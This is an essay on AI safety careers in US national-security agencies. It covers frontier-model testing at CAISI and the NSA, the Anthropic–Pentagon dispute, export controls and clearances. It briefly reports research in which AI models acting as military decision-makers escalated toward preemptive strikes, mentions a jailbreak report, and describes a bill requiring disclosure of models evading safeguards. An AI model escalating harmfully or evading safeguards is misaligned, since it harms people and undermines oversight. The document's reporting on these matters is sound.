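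Senator Mark Warner said that month that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One (2026), The Economist's defense editor later relayed a US official's claim that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of a security test of internal networks.

The Commerce Department allowed release to specific trusted partners, then ended the restriction on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The episode lasted 18 days. During the dispute, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

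### Where an expert could have changed the result

The best opportunity came before Lutnick signed the letter. An official with access to the jailbreak report could have given the same code to several other public models and compared the answers, probably in an afternoon. If Anthropic was right, the comparison would have shown that withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Otherwise, Lutnick would have had much better grounds for the order, and perhaps a reason to keep it in force longer.

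When the letter was being drafted, someone who knew how AI companies serve their customers could also have asked whether Anthropic was able to separate foreign users from American ones on a Friday evening. Officials might then have given the company a few days to comply, or exempted government users and Anthropic's own staff. As written, the letter locked the company's foreign employees, presumably including some who worked on safety, out of its models.

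A technical official could also have helped by saying what would end the restriction. Anthropic cannot prove that no jailbreak exists, and the company conceded in its statement that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present. The official could have proposed a test that Anthropic could pass, such as showing that the technique did not unlock abilities beyond those of rival models.

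However, the government already had people who understood Fable 5. In the weeks before its launch, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours working with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations to attack the model's safeguards. Nobody has shown publicly whether Lutnick or Bessent consulted the American testers. If they didn't, another tester at the NSA wouldn't have helped, though an adviser whom Bessent trusted might have made a big difference.

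In the encryption talks, by contrast, the companies went straight to the NSA and CAISI, so technical staff could assess the problem before the administration asked for a pause. Staff influence seems to depend heavily on whom the companies contact first.

### CAISI against the NSA

Before June, CAISI was the obvious place for testing. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers could see what the underlying model could do, ExecutiveGov reports.

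The June order demoted CAISI: its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is only consulted on the benchmark and the framework. NSPM-11 leaves out Commerce. The administration also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on June 30 asking it to let CAISI publish (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

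The arguments for the NSA are its technical depth and knowledge of real attackers. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the spy agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking, but wanted Commerce to have a role too. OpenAI and others in industry wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations.

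The NSA hacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and officials say it has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is therefore both a danger to the agency and a tool it wants. Its testers may assess such a model honestly, but outsiders cannot check. CAISI, by contrast, can in principle publish its results, and its mandate already covers biological as well as cyber risks.

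By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head. One director had lasted a few days in April. The next, Chris Fall, left after roughly three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry about political pressure on its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

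The center needs more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enhanced version of the center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, roughly seven to fifteen times the present budget, plus a larger sum to set up. The British institute's budget is already within that range. Congress could raise the appropriation, or Commerce could move money from existing funds, as the think tank IFP suggests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* raises the option of writing the center's role into law, which would make it harder for an administration to sideline.

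The NSA's center still works with CAISI on evaluations, and CAISI's agreements allow classified testing with experts from several agencies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. But the NSA director can designate models, and CAISI has no comparable authority.

### Which of these jobs need a clearance?

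The NSA and the other intelligence agencies generally require a security clearance, often at the Top Secret level with a polygraph test. Anyone who works on the classified benchmark, or uses secret intelligence to help companies protect their models, will also need a clearance. Some of the work at CAISI, the Energy Department, the federal personnel office and parts of the Treasury is unclassified, according to Horizon Launchpad.

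Of those places, CAISI and the Treasury matter a good deal here, because CAISI has agreements with five leading AI companies and the Treasury received Amazon's warning. A specialist who wanted to influence the Fable 5 decision might have done better in an unclassified job near Bessent than in a classified one at NSA headquarters. A clearance would still have helped with any classified evidence, and it makes moving between these offices much easier.

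### How much difference would one more person make?

Agencies are short of people. Some offices with important tasks under the June directives have at most a small handful of full-time AI staff, and Horizon Launchpad argues that one more expert can noticeably expand what such an office does. It was recruiting for a fellowship when it wrote this, so its claim calls for some caution, but staffing figures also suggest a shortage. The national cyber director's office has a few dozen employees, and CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

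Even where experts are scarce, the counterfactual impact of a job depends on whether better analysis would change a decision, and in several of these channels it often would not. A company can refuse a test, or a Cabinet secretary can act without asking the testers. The administration can also take work away from an office that a specialist has just joined, as happened at CAISI. It is also hard to predict which offices will matter, and few people in late 2025 would have picked the Treasury as the place to work on frontier AI.

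Company security is the strongest option for cleared staff. The NSA has information that companies lack and want, and useful work can go ahead without a decision from the White House. Building the benchmark comes next, because few people can do it well and the same test may apply to many models, though the result may have no consequences. Routine testing before release looks less promising for a cleared specialist, who could do similar work at CAISI, or at a frontier developer with a better chance of delaying a launch. Export controls have the most force, but a junior employee has little chance of influencing them.

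People outside government may also get another way into this work through an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which NSPM-11 ordered the personnel office to start setting up. It resembles the reserve corps that LawAI proposed. If the reserve works, it will weaken the case for joining an agency years in advance, but it would help much less with tasks that need constant attention, such as tracking foreign attempts to steal a model.

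## What can they change in how the government buys and uses AI, and what harm can they do?

The government has more say over the AI it uses than over the AI that companies release, because a customer can turn down a model that fails its tests. Specialists with security clearances can help decide how the Pentagon tests a model, who monitors it afterwards and which tasks it gets. In 2026 they had almost no say over what the contracts allowed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided that, and the one large supplier known to have refused the new terms lost its place as a supplier.

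### How a commercial model reaches military use

A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon has made it unusually easy to trace how the government came to buy and use one company's AI. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The company itself needed a Top Secret clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 officials authorized Claude for sensitive but unclassified data on government cloud systems. A month later the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

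The Pentagon and the cloud companies test how each new model Anthropic supplies behaves before anyone can use it in operations. Testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of people and with baseline results. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

Once the model is installed, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Any limit in the contract therefore works only if the customer follows it. If a model goes wrong in classified work, only government staff and cleared contractors can notice.

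A safety-minded official can change the least at the contract stage. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", so a contracting officer can't add a ban on a particular use. The officer can presumably still ask for other things, such as a list of known failures or prompt notice of security problems.

They have much more room to make changes in testing, as with the NSA's benchmark. A tester might find, for example, that a model that summarizes tidy reports well does badly when half the reports are forgeries. Someone also has to decide whether to keep checking the model after approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that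 three respondents weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. An official in one of those programs could write the missing requirements without the secretary of defense's approval.

Autonomous weapons must also comply with Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapons must pass realistic tests. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive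 this review if there is an urgent military need. Staff prepare the evidence these officials see, including how often a weapon failed and the conditions in which it hasn't been tried.

The directive offers little guidance on software that recommends targets to a human officer. Pentagon strategy documents emphasize that decisions stay with military leaders and authorized personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. But an officer who has twenty seconds to choose from a ranked list of targets may be exercising little judgment. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, cites research in which AI models acting as military decision-makers tended toward rapid escalation and preemptive strikes under time pressure. Checking for this tendency is useful work that the weapons review may never require.

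### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform for its workforce. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's reason on autonomous warfare was that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law, so "lawful" was a weak safeguard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

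When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since he would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

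Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

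Congress wrote the law behind that label with sabotage by adversaries in mind. The government's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2, warning that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

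### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining claim was that the department couldn't trust the company.

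On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorized. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defense work.

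On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens all defense contractors (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse judged a rehearing likely that day because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

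Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon signed agreements in May with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". As of September, officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

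The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes a serious argument for the government's side. It holds that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Many people who dislike how Hegseth behaved would accept that principle. But officials can only set sensible terms if someone tells them what a model can't do reliably. With the vendor's limits gone, the government's own staff must do this, so AFPI's argument is also a decent argument for hiring more safety specialists.

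### How much did the staff matter?

Officials below Hegseth had already examined Anthropic at length and approved it. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted the company's clearance while restrictions on both uses were in force, and the department had identified no supply chain risk before March 2. None of this slowed the decision to designate the company a supply chain risk. Defense regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation, but the rationale on file came from Michael, who runs research and engineering and had been negotiating the contract. The department later conceded making procedural errors.

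A technical adviser could have quickly checked and told Michael that Anthropic cannot access a model once the customer has installed it. That might still have changed nothing, since Hegseth had said publicly that he objected to a company holding "veto power" over the military.

The agencies' demand for the technology probably did more to soften the ban than any safety argument. In April, less than two months after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, news outlets reported that the NSA was deploying the company's Mythos model. That month, White House officials were also discussing further collaboration with Amodei.

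Routine testing turned out to matter in court. Anthropic described the Pentagon's tests to the California court, and Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why they would miss a hidden bias. The Washington court seemed less persuaded. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI helped justify treating Anthropic as a risk (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Safety researchers have said for years that these models are unpredictable, and Anthropic had asked for limits for that reason. In this case, the same point helped the government exclude Anthropic.

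Still, a public fight with the president is a poor guide to ordinary work. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and Hegseth can't have strong views about most of them. Staff have little influence over whether the department accepts limits on its power, but they probably have a good deal of influence over whether a particular tool works the way its users think it does.

### Three of ten posts filled

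The Pentagon's program for this sort of work, called Responsible AI, is in poor shape. As of February 2026, the Super Intelligence Office, then called the CDAO, had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI posts. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which draws on a GAO report from October. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

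These numbers could mean that the Pentagon badly needs recruits. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the council's gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Air Force officials, for instance, had trouble learning what others were doing while they built their own oversight structure. The department accepted both recommendations GAO made to it, to define how the council works and to deal with the staffing needs.

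The other reading is that the institution gives this work little weight. Officials said the council lapsed because of other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The AI office has also moved down the hierarchy. A former deputy secretary had wanted it to report directly to the deputy secretary so that it would be "empowered", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In August 2025 the Pentagon had it report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's post.

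The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, Hegseth's January strategy "clarified" that the term means using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Under that definition, removing Anthropic's two restrictions counts as responsible AI.

Some of the evidence points the other way. The council started meeting again in the same month that the office moved, so the move doesn't seem to have ended it. Andrew Mapes, now the office's second-in-command, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office deliver AI faster and focus on execution, though that doesn't fully answer concerns about oversight. The Pentagon also froze most civilian hiring in early 2025, so some of the posts may be empty because of the freeze and not because anyone decided the work was unimportant.

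Both readings are probably right, and they affect different jobs. Vacancies show there is work to do, but not that anyone will act on it. The second reading counts heavily against a headquarters job writing policy, because a policy writer depends on leaders who want the policy. It counts less against testing one system inside one program, where the program manager usually has their own reasons to want a tool that works. An applicant could learn a lot by asking when the office last stopped or delayed a deployment, and who decided to.

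### Less to see from outside

These questions became harder to answer in the autumn. The Super Intelligence Office redesigned its website after the renaming, and the leadership page now lists two people, Mapes and the office's head, Cameron Stanley. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that in November the Pentagon wouldn't confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and combining intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that the program director appointed in the summer had left and several other senior roles were unfilled.

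This may just be disorder after a reorganization. But recruits may not be able to find out who they would work for, and Congress will find it harder to know whom to question when something fails. Secrecy also makes good insiders more valuable, as it does with the NSA's classified benchmark.

Congress may give such people more to work with. In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require large AI contractors to report to the Pentagon on their models and security. Vincent lists the main terms:

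- The rules would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions.
- Contractors would report thefts of model weights and similar incidents within 72 hours of discovering them.
- They would report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem is material.
- They would describe past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

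For AI safety, this would be worth more than most of what the June directives set up, because the companies would have to comply. It would also bring in technical reports about misbehaving models, and someone with a clearance and the right background would have to work out which ones matter. An office with three people could easily let them pile up. The bill had not become law when Vincent described it, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

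### What national security practitioners believe

The survey mentioned earlier, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many people in these agencies already worry about advanced AI. The argument for sending safety specialists there assumes that they don't worry enough. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people each answered more than 70 questions. Of these people, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service.

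| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems arrive? | 63% expect them by 2032, and 80% by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers run from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050? | One in four respondents put it at 10% or more |
| Could operators detect and stop an AI agent that exceeds its limits? | 48% say it depends entirely on implementation; 26% call it difficult or impossible |
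| What is the top threat from advanced AI to US security? | Misuse by adversaries, which 72% rank in their top three |

Among those who answered both questions, 61% also rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. People in this group may still think the risk is low. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and would accept 1% is counted in the 61%, and the table shows that most respondents put the risk below 10%.

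The respondents were not typical of agency staff either. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. Ordinary program managers and intelligence analysts, whom most recruits would have to persuade, might answer very differently.

Even so, the results weaken the case for joining the government mainly to warn officials about losing control of AGI. Someone who joins for that reason will add little if the officials who deal with AI already expect AGI within a decade and share that fear. Respondents agreed that the government lacks its own independent capacity to test AI systems, and said it has no mechanism for acting on a warning that AI is escaping control. A recruit would therefore add more by building good tests than by explaining why tests matter.

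### Could a safety specialist make things worse?

Critics can bring four charges against this kind of work.

The first harm is the false reassurance mentioned earlier, where a safety expert lends legitimacy to dangerous uses. When a general tells Congress that specialists have reviewed a targeting system, few members will ask whether those specialists could have rejected it. This is easy to imagine given GAO's survey, since an expert might approve a system that had no safety requirements to meet.

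One reply to this charge is that the current leadership doesn't seem to want the safety field's blessing. The title of the Responsible AI section in Hegseth's January memo includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". Another is that a recruit can refuse to approve a system, or put objections in writing where an auditor may later find them. This second reply works only for people who would actually do so. Someone with a mortgage and a security clearance to protect may find it easier to sign than to object, so the charge gives recruits a good reason to decide beforehand what they won't approve.

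Critics also say that these specialists speed up military adoption, and the Pentagon's own documents support this claim. The stated purpose of Responsible AI is to overcome hesitancy and so get AI into use faster. In the survey, practitioners named poor AI literacy in the workforce, data systems and slow purchasing as the main limits on military AI, more than the technology itself. A skilled recruit immediately eases at least one of those limits.

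Defenders answer that adoption is coming anyway and that a careful person makes it safer. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. That is true when the danger is a tool that fails, such as one that misidentifies trucks, but it doesn't address the harm a surveillance system can do when it works perfectly. With eight companies supplying classified networks, one employee won't change the overall pace much, but may speed up a particular program by months. Whether this is harmful depends on the program. Faster adoption is mostly good for software that finds security holes in the Pentagon's own networks, but that is much harder to say of software that picks targets.

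A third worry is that specialists may lower their standards. People who stay in an institution tend to adjust to it, and it is more comfortable to ask whether a system is lawful than whether it is safe. After a few years, a specialist who arrived with strict views may be defending a test that every system passes. If the Pentagon's tests then become the model for civilian ones, the civilian tests will be weak too.

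Standards might be even weaker if nobody involved understood the technology, but a weak test with an expert's name on it may be harder to replace than one everybody knows is bad. Experts can reduce that risk by tying their work to rules that don't depend on the office's current attitudes, such as the realistic testing that Directive 3000.09 requires, by comparing results with testers elsewhere where secrecy rules allow it, and by leaving after a few years.

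The last charge is that cleared work makes a government AGI project more likely. Each specialist who helps fit a private model into military systems adds to the military's dependence on such models, which The Cairo Review lists among the triggers for a government takeover. According to the essay, officials will look for legal tools if a lab refuses certain uses or its employees revolt against defense work. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits that prediction well.

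The Pentagon's conduct so far fits poorly with the idea that it would take over an AI company. It was already using Claude on classified work, and when it couldn't get the terms it wanted, it went to other suppliers. As long as several companies offer similar models on the government's terms, taking one over would give the Pentagon little that it can't buy. The risk of a takeover would grow if one company pulled far ahead of the rest. An official with a security clearance could lower that risk slightly by making sure that military systems can switch between models, which is good purchasing practice anyway. People who take cleared jobs because they fear an unsafe state project should at least avoid work that helps create one.

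## Which skills, contacts and credentials keep their value?

Most people who take a cleared job eventually leave it, taking with them career capital, which is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make someone more useful in later jobs. If no government AGI project ever starts, knowledge of how agencies make decisions will probably keep its value best. The clearance itself is less durable, because someone who has been out of cleared work for two years may need a new investigation to get it back.

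| Part of career capital | How people gain it | Who outside government wants it | How fast it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Testing models, securing networks | AI companies, evaluation groups | Within a year or two for work on current models; more slowly for security |
| Knowledge of how agencies decide | Drafting, budgeting and sitting through reviews | Policy teams, think tanks, contractors | Over five years or so, faster after a reorganization |
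| Contacts | Working on the same problems | The same employers | When the contact leaves, which can be months for a political appointee |
| Clearance | An employer's sponsorship and a background investigation | Companies with classified contracts | Sharply, about two years after the job ends |
| Reputation | Work that others can see or vouch for | Nearly everyone | Slowly, but it can become a liability when power changes hands |

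Official rules set the rate for the clearance. The other rates are rough estimates.

### Skill and inside knowledge

A tester who works on the NSA's classified benchmark learns to choose realistic tasks and spot misleading scores, skills that AI companies and outside evaluation groups need. But testing methods change with each generation of models, and research skill probably becomes outdated even faster. Knowing how to protect a data center from a foreign intelligence service should stay useful longer, because buildings, suppliers and bribable employees change more slowly than models do. In either case, a future employer can't inspect the classified work, so it has to rely on references or its own tests.

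How agencies make decisions is harder to learn from outside, including when in the budget year a proposal is due and who can quietly block it. People mostly learn this by drafting proposals and seeing some of them fail.

Some of this knowledge keeps its value because budget cycles and classification rules change slowly, but knowledge of the organization chart goes out of date faster. Someone who left the Pentagon at the start of 2025 would have missed the demotion of its AI office and the renaming, and would never have seen the NSA decide which models count as dangerous.

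### How long a clearance stays usable

The regulation on contractors' clearances, 32 CFR 117.10, sets no fixed period for how long a clearance stays good after a job ends. A new employer can pick up an old clearance if the person is still eligible and the investigation behind it is still current. Under a 2018 directive, an agency that accepts an investigation more than seven years old must immediately start a new one. People in cleared work often say the limit is 24 months, a figure that Jones, in *The 24-Month Clock*, traces to the regulation's predecessor, a Pentagon manual that stopped governing contractors in February 2021.

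A table elsewhere in the federal regulations (last checked by the legal site CustomsMobile in April 2026) still requires a new full investigation for Top Secret access after a break of 24 months or more. ClearanceJobs' *Can a security clearance be reinstated after it has been terminated?* gives the same limit and adds that special access can require a new background form after 60 days.

The rules for people returning are set to become more generous. According to ClearanceJobs' *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding*, someone who returns within 36 months will fill in a new questionnaire and give fingerprints, and will be investigated again only if a problem turns up. For someone who returns between 36 months and five years, investigators will run selected checks. These rules take effect only once the government has moved to a new system of investigations, which officials projected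 for fiscal year 2027. The computer system behind the change still needs a projected $2.2 billion through 2031, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, so the move could well be delayed.

For now, anyone leaving should count on two years, or less if their investigation is already old. They can't extend the period themselves. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require agencies to end the automated background checks when a person stops working for the government. Only an employer with a real need for access can restart the process.

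Such an employer values a live clearance because it avoids the long wait for a new one. The 2018 directive gives agencies five business days to accept an existing clearance, and Knouff (2026), in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, told them to aim for three. This advantage tends to steer people toward employers with classified contracts, since someone who spent three years at an ordinary nonprofit would lose it.

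### What employers advertise for

In December 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to behave), advertised for a *US/NatSec Specialist*, a job that closely fits a former intelligence officer. Candidates needed at least six years of professional experience, including at least three in the US intelligence community, the State Department or the Pentagon. They also needed a wide network and a current or past security clearance at any level. The pay was $150,000 to $240,000.

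Apollo treated experience with AI as only a bonus. It already has people who understand models, and wanted someone who understands Washington. Its clearance requirement also suggests that a lapsed clearance keeps some value, perhaps because it shows the holder once passed the investigation.

OpenAI needs people with active clearances, but for security administration rather than safety research. Its *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* runs the company's most restricted classified programs and earns $158,000 to $225,000 plus equity. Applicants must already have Top Secret eligibility, access to compartmented intelligence and a recent counterintelligence polygraph. The manager can stop work that would break security rules, but that authority doesn't cover a model that behaves dangerously within those rules. OpenAI also offers a *Personnel Security Specialist* $126,000 to $175,000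 plus equity to manage employees' clearances. A safety researcher leaving the NSA would be an unusual candidate for either job.

Other employers want national security expertise but don't require a government career. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute advertised for an *AI & National Security Lead* at $133,869 to $210,000. It asked for a master's degree, a year each of research, policy engagement and public speaking or media work, and at least one scholarly article. It did not list a clearance or government service. A think tank researcher could meet those requirements in a couple of years, while an analyst with ten years of excellent classified work might still lack the article.

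The highest-paying job in this group is *Senior Director, National Security* at Security Level 5, an organization concerned with protecting frontier AI from hostile states. The listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board offers $180,000 to $280,000, and much of the work is building trusted relationships across the government.

These advertisements show what employers hoped to find, but not whom they hired or how many people applied. Apollo encouraged people who didn't meet every requirement to apply, so the three years it asked for in intelligence may have been negotiable. A salary also doesn't show whether the job reduces any risk from AI. And a handful of vacancies is a weak reason to commit to a long apprenticeship. Someone who starts their first job in 2027 would reach Apollo's six-year minimum in 2033, when the organization may want something else.

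### The law on lobbying former colleagues

A former official can usually join an AI company straight away. What federal criminal law restricts is contact with the government on the new employer's behalf. The main limits are in section 207 of title 18, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*:

- For life, former executive branch employees may not try to influence federal officials on a specific contract, investigation or similar matter between identified parties if they worked on it personally and substantially.
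- For two years, the same ban covers matters of this kind that were pending under their official responsibility during their last year in the job.
- For one year, senior officials may not lobby their old department on any matter. The most senior, such as Cabinet secretaries, face a broader two-year ban.

Someone who negotiated the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic could never lobby the department for the company about that agreement. An analyst who wrote general AI policy would be much freer, because general policy isn't a matter between identified parties. The law mostly allows former employees to give advice behind the scenes, and it has an exception for purely scientific or technical information if they follow the agency's procedures. That exception could help a safety researcher explain a test result.

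The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) describes further limits on procurement staff and on certain former high-level officials who work for foreign governments. Some procurement staff cannot accept pay from a contractor for a year after handling one of its large contracts. These restrictions are not much of an obstacle for junior technical staff, but they matter more to senior officials, whose contacts are worth most in the first year, when the ban applies.

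### Do contacts survive a change of administration?

Anthropic is the best test so far of whether government contacts keep their value, and the result is discouraging. The watchdog Revolving Door Project counted 14 former Biden officials there, from the White House and departments including Commerce and Defense. Anthropic tried to balance them with senior former Trump officials. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reported that the company's chief executive pointed to those hires in October 2025, after criticism from the White House. Four months later, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

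By then the Biden contacts had become a liability. In March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, publicly criticized Biden's AI staff for going to Anthropic as soon as they left office, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). In June, during the fight over Fable 5, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said it was as if the two sides "just speak in different languages" (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

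Still, the Pentagon dispute was about which uses of Claude to allow, so better contacts might not have settled it. Relations could also have been worse without those hires.

Contacts can also lose their value without an election. Axios reported that by June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the administration's AI policy, was preparing to leave. Career officials normally stay longer than appointees, so a cleared specialist's ordinary colleagues will probably remain useful contacts longer than anyone famous. That is less certain than it used to be, given how many people have left agencies such as CISA.

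Political contacts can also lose their value and later regain it. Chris Fall ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and became head of CAISI in April 2026, more than five years after that term ended. The contacts of the former Biden officials at Anthropic may likewise become useful again if a Democrat becomes president in January 2029.

### Four careers

Jason Matheny has moved between government and research institutes several times. According to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), Matheny worked at Oxford University and the World Bank, among other places, before running IARPA, which funds advanced research for the intelligence agencies. Matheny then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, led White House policy on technology and national security, and became president of RAND in July 2022. CSET's *Jason Matheny*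 adds that Matheny co-led the government's 2016 plan for AI research and development. Matheny built this career without a government AGI project. But Matheny also has a doctorate and three other degrees, so it is hard to tell how much the IARPA job helped.

Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology and national security policy at the National Security Council under Biden, according to The Daily Beast. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reports that Chhabra now leads Anthropic's national security policy. The company evidently still wanted that knowledge after Chhabra's party lost the White House. But most people with clearances never hold a post that senior, and a few years as a junior analyst might not attract the same offer.

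Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar spent most of his career before Anthropic outside the security agencies. He was an aide in Obama's White House, a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In 2026 Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer, responsible for relations with the US government, among others (The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

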